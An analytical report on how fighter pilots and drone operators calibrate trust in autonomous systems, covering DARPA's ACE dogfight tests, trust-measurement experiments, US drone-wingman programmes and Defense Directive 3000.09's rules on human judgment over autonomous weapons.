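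The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. In September 2023, the X-62A, flown by AI, fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, the first such test in the air. Two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety. Officials have not said who won.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, two aircraft flying straight at each other would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds, but a pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery. A safety pilot therefore had to judge whether the approach looked normal before seeing whether the software would turn away.

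The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, which is encouraging but weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if they had not intervened on any of the 21 flights, software that needed an intervention on one flight in ten would produce that record about 11 percent of the time. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, sometimes loading changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. Good behaviour by one version is only partial evidence about the next, so a pilot would have to decide how far to trust each software version as well as the aircraft.

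Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms", the safety and ethical rules that human pilots learn, while still achieving the aims of the fight. That describes the software's trustworthiness, whereas Lee and See define trust as the pilot's attitude, which may differ. Valpiani added that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the testers did not expect. A safe but unfamiliar manoeuvre could easily unsettle a pilot, whereas pilots already knew the Auto-GCAS pull-up.

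### Where pilots look and when they take over

ACE researchers also studied pilots' trust in AI. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School ran another trust experiment in simulators, and DARPA planned follow-up flights in the X-62A.

The L-29 is useful because the pilot feels real acceleration and faces real danger. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots fly nine short combat scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored the agent and did a separate mission-management task. The researchers measured whether pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they visually checked it, and their mental workload, then compared these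 possible signs of trust with the pilots' own reports of trust.

The experiment showed that researchers can record such signs during live combat manoeuvres. It did not sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. A controller needs that distinction to determine whether to encourage or discourage reliance.

Taking over the controls is the clearest of the three signs, but it may come too late to help, and some pilots will never do it. Gaze changes all the time, which makes it more useful to a controller but harder to interpret. A pilot who rarely looks at the autonomy display may trust the agent or be absorbed in the mission task. She may also be monitoring the agent by feeling the seat press against her in every turn, which an eye tracker would miss.

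Workload poses a similar problem because it may change with the phase of combat. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) set out to identify which phases of air combat raise or lower the pilot's workload while an AI flies, considering factors such as the distance between the aircraft. If workload rises whenever the opponent gets close, a controller that ignores the opponent's position could wrongly classify a hard moment in the fight as a loss of trust.

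### Deciding when trust is wrong

DARPA chose SoarTech to work on measuring trust. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from physiological data and their interactions with the system. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes the company's approach to the next step, comparing that trust with how good the autonomy is.

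Taylor borrows a rule from Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities. P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by flying manually, P_auto is the chance that the autonomy would succeed, and P_trust is the pilot's estimate of P_auto. The pilot overtrusts the autonomy if

P_trust > P_man > P_auto

and undertrusts it if

P_trust < P_man < P_auto

For example, a pilot might have a 70 percent chance of winning a particular fight by hand.

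| Autonomy's real chance | Pilot's estimate of it | Result under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80% | Overtrust: she leaves it on when she would do better herself |
| 80% | 60% | Undertrust: she takes over when it would do better |
| 80% | 99% | No correction needed: she is right to leave it on |

The rule ignores errors that don't change who should fly, which spares the pilot unnecessary prompts. But in the last row she expects the autonomy to fail once in a hundred fights, when it will actually fail once in five. She is right to leave it on, but she will probably check it too rarely. This is overtrust by the usual definition, and it matters a great deal when the pilot's main decision is how to divide her attention.

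The rule also requires a current value for P_auto. SoarTech planned for an independent assessor to estimate it from the autonomy's past performance in similar situations. The company built a virtual reality cockpit that displayed this estimate in the pilot's helmet, for instance as a 75 percent chance of winning within 30 seconds. A second indicator showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. A third gave a few seconds' warning of the direction and force of the next manoeuvre, similar to the chevrons in Auto-GCAS.

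Pilots found the second indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute and would be useful only if it was reliable. If the display shows 75 percent and the true figure is 60, detecting the error with reasonable confidence would take about 50 fights, and in ACE the software might have changed several times by then. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated it.

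Taylor also found that different developers' autonomy software did not supply equivalent data, so a display designed for one agent might show less for another. The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, much faster than a pilot can read, so the designers had to slow the display down. The slower display is readable but slightly out of date, which could matter when the aircraft are a second apart.

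### Calibrating attention in flight

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) focuses on the pilot's attention. In the experiment, partly funded by ACE, pilots did combat-related tasks other than flying during live aerial manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. They did these tasks with and without a new attention calibration system, and the researchers measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

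With the system, overall task performance and trust rose and cognitive workload fell. A simple example shows how a system concerned with monitoring could reduce workload. Suppose each glance at the autonomy takes one second. In the tightest quarter of a fight, a problem becomes dangerous 5 seconds after it starts, and in the rest it takes 20 seconds.

| Glances | Share of time spent looking | Problems caught in time in the tight phase |
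| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 10 seconds throughout | 10% | Half |
| Every 5 seconds throughout | 20% | All |
| Every 5 seconds in the tight phase, every 20 otherwise | 9% | All |

A pilot who checks at the right times can therefore catch more problems with fewer checks. These figures are invented and assume that every check reveals any problem, but they show why the timing of checks may be a better target than the level of trust.

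The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that such a system can help in a moving aircraft. It is weaker evidence of how much the system would help in combat, because the agents were simulated and the pilots did not face the unplanned errors of real combat software. Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserved it. The experiment only compared having the system with not having it, so it doesn't show whether a much simpler prompt, such as a tone whenever the opponent comes within a set distance, would have worked as well.

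### Directing four drones from an F-16

A pilot who directs several drones can't feel what the drones are doing and has to rely on a display. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied this arrangement at CAE, a flight simulator and training company. Fourteen military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones from a tablet.

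Their job was to find and destroy enemy air defences. In each of four missions, lasting up to 15 minutes, they had to decide whether each of five radar tracks was a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into one confidence score, and participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also look up each drone's own data to check the score. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right. In two of the missions some fishing boats turned hostile, and participants had to fly around them.

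The tablet also asked participants how much they trusted the system, on a scale from 1 to 5. They could answer whenever they liked, but the question blinked if they had not answered for 45 seconds. CAE had introduced this continuous trust score in a simulated search and rescue task, described in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023). The new study also used a version of the score that gave more weight to answers given soon after a report.

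Weighted trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with accurate early recommendations and 2.37 in the two with inaccurate early recommendations. Scielzo and Lin describe this as a comparison of accurate and inaccurate recommendations, but each pair includes a mission in which accuracy changed after the third track. The first pair had eight accurate recommendations out of ten, and the second had two.

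(The study's design table gives different accuracy patterns for missions 3 and 4 than its results section does. The results section's version, used here, fits the trust scores much better.)

### First impressions

Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. The mission averages partly support this. If trust were 4 when recommendations are accurate and 2 when they are not, the averages would depend on how quickly trust responds to changes in accuracy.

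| Mission | Accurate recommendations | Average if trust follows accuracy at once | Average if the first three settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | All five | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | First three only | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | Last two only | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | None | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the experiment, missions 1 and 3 differed significantly, but missions 2 and 3 did not, and neither did missions 1 and 4. This pattern looks more like the last column. However, with 28 people, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. Comparing each person's ratings just before and just after the change in accuracy would be a stronger test. Trust might also have adjusted to the new accuracy if the missions had continued, since participants saw only two tracks after the change.

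Scielzo and Lin also think trust reset with each mission, perhaps because the system was so unpredictable. Half of its recommendations over the four missions were wrong. No air force would knowingly field such a system, and trust would probably differ less between systems that were right 85 and 95 percent of the time. Ranes and colleagues' Army aviators hardly responded even to a larger difference in reliability.

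If early accuracy anchors trust, an enemy could exploit this by letting the drones find a few real radars before they reach the decoys. A pilot who had come to trust the drones by then would probably waste missiles on the decoys. A display could counter this by showing recent accuracy separately from accuracy over the whole mission, though in combat the pilot may not find out for hours whether a destroyed target was real.

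Pilots also have to tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone, which did not significantly lower the pilots' trust. They may have doubted only the faulty drone, which would be good calibration, or overlooked its errors, which would be poor calibration. The sample was small, so the study may also have missed a real drop in trust.

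### Trust scores, performance and pulse

Participants in the CAE study identified more tracks correctly and followed more recommendations when the recommendations were good, or at least started well. But their continuous trust scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy or compliance. The study's discussion describes the continuous score as related to performance, but the results show this only for a questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission, which correlated with accuracy (0.41) and compliance (0.48).

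The questionnaire's correlations are not good evidence that trust improves performance. Accurate recommendations would raise both trust and performance, and participants already knew from the reports how well they had done. Oddly, the continuous score showed no significant correlation with performance, although it also rose strongly with good recommendations, which alone should have linked the two. The way the researchers combined the data may explain this, so the missing correlation doesn't prove that the score is useless. But the study gives little support for a controller that uses the score to predict performance.

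Workload was clearly related to behaviour in only one mission, which began with bad recommendations and included hostile boats. People who reported higher workload in that mission complied less and identified fewer tracks correctly. In the Army experiment, compliance rose with workload, though the researchers there defined compliance differently. A designer therefore can't assume whether higher workload will raise or lower compliance.

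Each participant wore a wrist sensor. Much of the data was lost because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and the experimenters made mistakes. Only the pilots' heart-rate data remained usable, and it was noisy. Scielzo and Lin found that heart rates within 30 seconds of a report on a decision differed significantly from heart rates at other times.

Pulse readings taken near a report were lower than those taken at other times by only about 0.07 standard deviations. If the readings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reading from near a report would be lower than one from another time in about 52 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The difference probably reached statistical significance because there were so many readings. The comparison also combined reports that the participant had been right with reports that the participant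 had been wrong. At most, it shows that pilots' pulse responds to feedback, not that pulse indicates how much they trust the drones.

### The US drone programme in December 2026

The US Air Force is already buying drone wingmen, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In June 2026 it awarded the first production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 Vengeance and to Anduril for the FQ-44 Fury (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It bought the software that flies the missions under separate contracts (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In September it received an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

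The drones are due to enter service around the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that the Air Force has raised its target to at least 500. Buying the software separately from the aircraft may make it easier to improve, but two drones that look the same could then behave differently, so pilots would need to know which software each one was running.

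In early October an F-22 pilot controlled a pre-production Fury drone in flight for the first time. 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, citing the Air Force, reports that the pilot gave a single drone high-level tactical commands, which its onboard software interpreted and carried out in simulated combat tasks. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, reports that F-22s are due to be the first fighters to control the drones in service. The test showed that the commands and the software work together, but because it used only one drone, it provides little evidence of how many a pilot can manage.

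The number of drones per crewed fighter remains unsettled. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that past proposals have ranged from three to eight. If each drone needed 8 seconds of the pilot's attention every minute, three drones would take up 24 seconds, leaving more than half of each minute for the pilot's own aircraft and the fight. Eight would take 64 seconds, which is more than a minute. To direct eight drones, the pilot would have to command them as groups or check each one less often, and both require more trust in the software.

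Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a conference on 1 December that the service could "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wants the controls to be as intuitive as a phone, which hides complex electronics behind a simple screen.

A simple display would reduce reading, but the confidence score in the CAE study was about as simple as a display can be, and people made worse decisions when it was wrong. Their tablet also let them look at each drone's data, which seems a sensible compromise if they have time. A designer could also show how many of the four drones agree. Even that could mislead, because four drones with the same type of sensor might all be fooled by the same decoy, as two Patriot batteries were by a false track in 2003.

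The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to pass control of a drone to one another during a mission. A pilot who receives a drone has not seen how it behaved earlier. If its sensors have been faulty for an hour, she will not know unless the previous controller tells her or she finds it in the drone's log. Gettysburg's incoming watch was in the same position with the ship's IFF.

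### Gaze, button presses and pulse in a real cockpit

A closed loop based on pulse seems the least promising. The CAE researchers lost much of their data even in a stationary simulator, and in a real fighter, hard turns, physical strain and fear can all change a pilot's heart rate for reasons unrelated to trust. Better sensors would solve the wireless problem but would not separate these effects from changes in trust.

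Button presses are easy to record and require no extra effort from the pilot when they are part of the job. Rejecting a recommendation or opening a drone's sensor data gives the system some evidence of the pilot's trust, though the armour experiment shows how easily a controller can mistake a rejection for distrust. Asking the pilot for a trust score is more direct but takes attention. A prompt every 45 seconds would appear up to 20 times in a 15-minute mission, and a pilot in a real fight would probably ignore many of them. The trust score therefore seems better suited to experiments, where researchers can use it to test less intrusive measures.

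Gaze is the most promising measure, especially for finding out what a pilot has seen. In *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, Schwerd and Schulte use eye tracking to estimate a fighter pilot's awareness of the situation and trigger alerts that guide attention. If a drone reports a new missile site and the pilot has not looked at that part of the screen, the system can draw her attention to it without estimating whether she trusts the drone. The estimate of awareness can still be wrong, since people sometimes look at a message without taking it in, but gaze is much more direct evidence of awareness than of trust.

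Even this requires accurate eye tracking. At a distance of 70 centimetres, an error of two degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by about 2.4 centimetres, which could be enough to indicate the wrong drone on a tablet. Designers could correct such errors during flight by assuming that pilots look at what they touch, but *Interaction-based Implicit Calibration of Eye-Tracking* finds that the relationship between gaze and touch differs between people and may depend on experience. A pilot who knows the screen well may press a button without looking at it.

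A system that tried to detect overtrust from gaze would also produce many false prompts if overtrust were rare. For example, if a pilot overtrusts the drones in 5 percent of a mission's minutes, and the system prompts the pilot in 80 percent of those minutes and 20 percent of the others, only about one prompt in six will be justified.

For the near future, a system that directs the pilot's attention looks more practical than one that tries to adjust trust. It could prompt the pilot about events the aircraft can measure, such as an approaching opponent or a drone leaving its assigned area, and use gaze tracking to suppress prompts about things the pilot has already seen. It would not need to estimate trust, and a mistake would usually lead only to an unnecessary glance.

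Adjusting trust would also require a reliable value for P_auto, which these sensors can't supply because they only measure the pilot. An assessor that relies on past performance in similar situations would be least accurate against a new form of jamming or an unfamiliar decoy.

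## US Directive 3000.09: what the rules ask of the operator's role

Armed drones of this kind must meet the conditions in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 before US forces can use them. Some of these conditions concern what operators can see, understand and stop. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a comment on the 2023 update quoted by Breaking Defense.

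The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it again and ordered yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline passed on 3 September. Almost three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still treated the 2023 review process as current in *Winning by the Rules*, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text since. So the January 2023 text is the best guide to the rules in December 2026, though the Pentagon could replace it at any time.

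### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The central rule of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is that a weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Reviewers must check that the design allows for this judgment in both planning and use, so a commander could exercise much of it before launch.

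The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. If an enemy has jammed the link to the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement.

A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Patriot's automatic mode is autonomous by these definitions, and its semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous.

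A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. This distinction affects how drones with onboard guidance are classified. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was sent to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that its operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". Under the US definitions, a drone sent to find any propane tank would be autonomous, while one sent to hit a particular tank its operator had picked out would be semi-autonomous, even if software guided it all the way.

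### Which weapons get a senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Wood and Hamilton point out that legal review and testing are separate from this approval process, though all three draw on much of the same evidence.

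Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks are also exempt, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit these exemptions when they defend against missiles, so the kinds of weapon involved in the 2003 and 2024 shootdowns would probably not need a senior review today. They would still have to meet the directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces.

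The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how designers intend the weapon to work, not on what its operators do. Suppose a weapon recommends 100 engagements, five of them wrong. One crew approves all 100, while another rejects four of the wrong ones and five of the right ones. The directive puts the weapon in the same category for both crews, although by Hawley's test it is automatic in practice when the first crew uses it.

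The directive covers only weapons, so it may not apply to software that only recommends targets. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

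In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review or the general rules on judgment and interfaces.

### What a tester could measure

To help operators make informed decisions, the directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that clearly shows which actions they must take and which the system will take. It also requires "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. It doesn't prescribe specific operator measurements for these rules, but testers could use measurements like these.

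| Requirement | Possible measurement |
| --- | --- |
| Operators understand who does what | Pause a simulated engagement without warning and ask what the system will do next if nobody touches it |
| Feedback on system status | Introduce a fault, such as missing IFF replies, and record how many crews notice and how soon |
| Clear ways to activate and deactivate | Time how long a busy crew takes to stop an engagement, and count wrong switches |
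| Engagements stay within set limits | Cut the link or move the target out of the area, and count attacks that continue |
| Operators know the system's limitations | Ask how often it will be right in several conditions, and compare the answers with test results |
| Appropriate human judgment | Mix wrong recommendations with right ones and record how often crews reject each |

The first test might have exposed the misunderstanding about "ready" launchers that led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003. The second concerns a problem close to what happened on Gettysburg. A status light that showed only whether the IFF equipment had power would probably have satisfied a careless tester, but it would not have shown the crew that replies weren't reaching the screen.

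The first four rows are fairly easy to score. For the last two, testers would also need to decide what result is good enough. The directive has a senior official oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomy's performance, but it has no equivalent for the performance of the operators who supervise it.

Testing whether operators meet a minimum rate for rejecting wrong recommendations would require many staged errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that crews reject at least 80 percent of wrong recommendations, the Pentagon would need to test them on at least 14 and see them reject every one, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. Showing a rate of at least 95 percent would take 59, again with every one rejected. Both figures assume that the decisions are independent. If the weapon is wrong once in 100 recommendations, it would take about 5,900 recommendations for 59 errors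 to occur naturally.

Testers would therefore have to stage most of the errors. But crews who see an error in every third recommendation, as participants in the convoy experiments did, may become more suspicious than crews who see one in a hundred. A realistic test would hide a few errors in long stretches of normal operation. It would take longer and cost more, but it is probably the only way to find out how crews behave when they are bored.

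### What the directive leaves out about trust

The directive requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. This is the closest the directive comes to addressing calibration, and it doesn't mention trust, reliance or workload. The military services must also certify that operators have had training in exercising judgment.

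That goes well beyond the training of Patriot crews in 2003. But a service can certify that soldiers completed a course without knowing whether they would reject a false track. An operator may list a system's weaknesses in a classroom and still accept its advice under pressure.

Officials could read some of the directive's other provisions as covering calibration. Its definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so a crew's uncritical acceptance of a wrong classification could count as a failure that designers must make less likely. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that there is a way to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use. As part of that monitoring, a service could record how often crews overrule the weapon and whether they were right.

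The directive leaves a larger gap around software updates. It requires designers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly, and it requires further testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. It doesn't specifically require anyone to check that operators know what an update has changed. If an update makes a weapon better against decoys but worse in rain, a crew's experience with the old version becomes a poor guide to the new one, and the periodic training reviews the directive requires might come months later.

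Wood and Hamilton describe a similar problem for the reviewers. Developers have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next, and even a small change in the data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton propose that legal and operational advisers work inside defence companies during development, advising when asked. This could bring operators' needs into the design early, when changes are easier to make. Because companies could decline the advice, it would not replace an independent test.

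Monitoring after fielding may also be weaker in practice than the rules require. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

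The survey suggests that testers should not count on later monitoring to catch problems with operators' reliance that testing missed. It doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because it covered only ten projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

### Asking soldiers how much they trust a weapon

The US Army has been working on a questionnaire to measure soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons. Testers could easily use one after every trial, and a sudden fall in trust might alert them to a problem that the system's logs did not record.

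But testers should not treat a high trust score as a pass. Among the Army aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues, reported trust did not predict how long they left the automation on. In Johnson and colleagues' drone experiment, one kind of training kept trust higher without helping crews overcome failures.

A questionnaire could measure calibration only if testers also knew how well the weapon had performed. It would need separate questions for different functions and conditions. Suppose a weapon identifies 95 percent of targets correctly in clear conditions and 60 percent when there are decoys, but its crew expects 90 percent in clear conditions and 88 percent with decoys. A single question about trust would show only that the crew is fairly confident. Separate questions would show that the crew is roughly right about clear conditions but badly overestimates the weapon against decoys.

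Testers should also ask for these estimates before telling crews how the weapon performed. In the CAE study, the questionnaire came after this feedback, which made the answers hard to interpret.

### Does experience with AI protect against automation bias?

If training is the directive's main safeguard against misplaced trust, it matters whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They ran an online experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

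Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After answering, some saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. The researchers also asked participants about their knowledge of AI and their experience with it.

People with the least AI experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little experience were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most experience. Task difficulty and the description of the AI system also affected reliance.

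If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI could make some of them more likely to accept its mistakes. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it compared people who already differed in experience rather than training anyone. People who seek out experience with AI may also differ from others in education, age or enthusiasm for technology.

The other main limitation is that the participants were members of the public. They had no rules of engagement and no crew to consult, and they were not under attack. They had also learned the task only minutes earlier, whereas a trained operator may have good reasons to overrule the machine. General familiarity with AI is also different from knowing how a particular radar fails. The sample is large, however, and covers countries with very different AI industries, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect one country's attitudes.

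Professional experience does not reliably remove the bias either. In the simulator study that Konaev and colleagues describe, more experienced pilots were less likely to notice automation failures. An obvious next step is to repeat the aircraft task with air defence crews before and after training, using errors typical of their own equipment.

### Judgment, control or command

Officials who defend the directive value its flexibility. Before the 2023 update, Horowitz said the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, Breaking Defense reports. The case for flexibility is strongest in air defence, since a ship facing dozens of missiles may be safer if its crew supervises the whole defence than if it approves each shot. Before a planned strike on a building, operators may have hours to check the target. Requiring the same human action in both cases would be too strict for the ship or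 too loose for the strike.

Flexibility also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has broken the rule. "Positive human control" in air defence had the same weakness, and by Hawley's account it had little effect on Patriot. Precedents might clarify what "appropriate" means, but the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop (2023), so outsiders can't learn from past decisions how much judgment reviewers considered enough.

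The pressure to field weapons quickly makes this more important. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", NPR reports. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked him how he would limit the danger to US and allied forces if an update to the directive shortened testing or restricted operators' judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive is now at the centre of a wider debate in Washington about whether the government has adequate safeguards for AI in military operations.

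Advocates of "meaningful human control" want firmer limits. They generally argue that a person should understand what a weapon will attack and be able to prevent the attack, and that weapons that make this impossible should be illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) combines meaningful human control with constraints on design and oversight throughout a weapon's life.

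Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for a binding treaty because operators cannot really control a drone once an enemy has jammed it. After that, only decisions made before launch matter, and the operator may never have seen the target. He thinks existing law relies too much on individual intent, and wants to place obligations on states that field such weapons and make the companies that build them liable. This seems fairer than blaming an operator for failing to supervise a drone he could not contact.

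But "meaningful" is nearly as vague as "appropriate". The crew that shot down the Tornado probably had formal control, but not the time or information to use it well. A treaty that required human approval without setting standards for time and information could produce more operators who approve whatever the screen shows.

Governments have so far made more progress on definitions than on control. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reports that 168 countries welcomed a preliminary agreement in September 2026 on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but that its text weakened the language on control. In Washington, the definitions are still disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's existing ones over starting again.

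Hepworth and colleagues (2026) propose "meaningful human command", which applies mission command to machines. The commander sets the purpose and limits, and the machine chooses how to proceed. This suits a drone that will lose its link better than a rule requiring continuous control, and it is compatible with the directive's requirement that weapons keep to their commander's intentions.

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a human subordinate who receives an unclear order can use common sense, and often knows when the commander would want him to stop. Under this approach, a commander's trust needs to be well calibrated before launch, when there is no behaviour to watch. Testers could measure this calibration by asking commanders to write their orders and predict what the weapon will do in a series of unexpected situations, then comparing the predictions with what it does in simulation.
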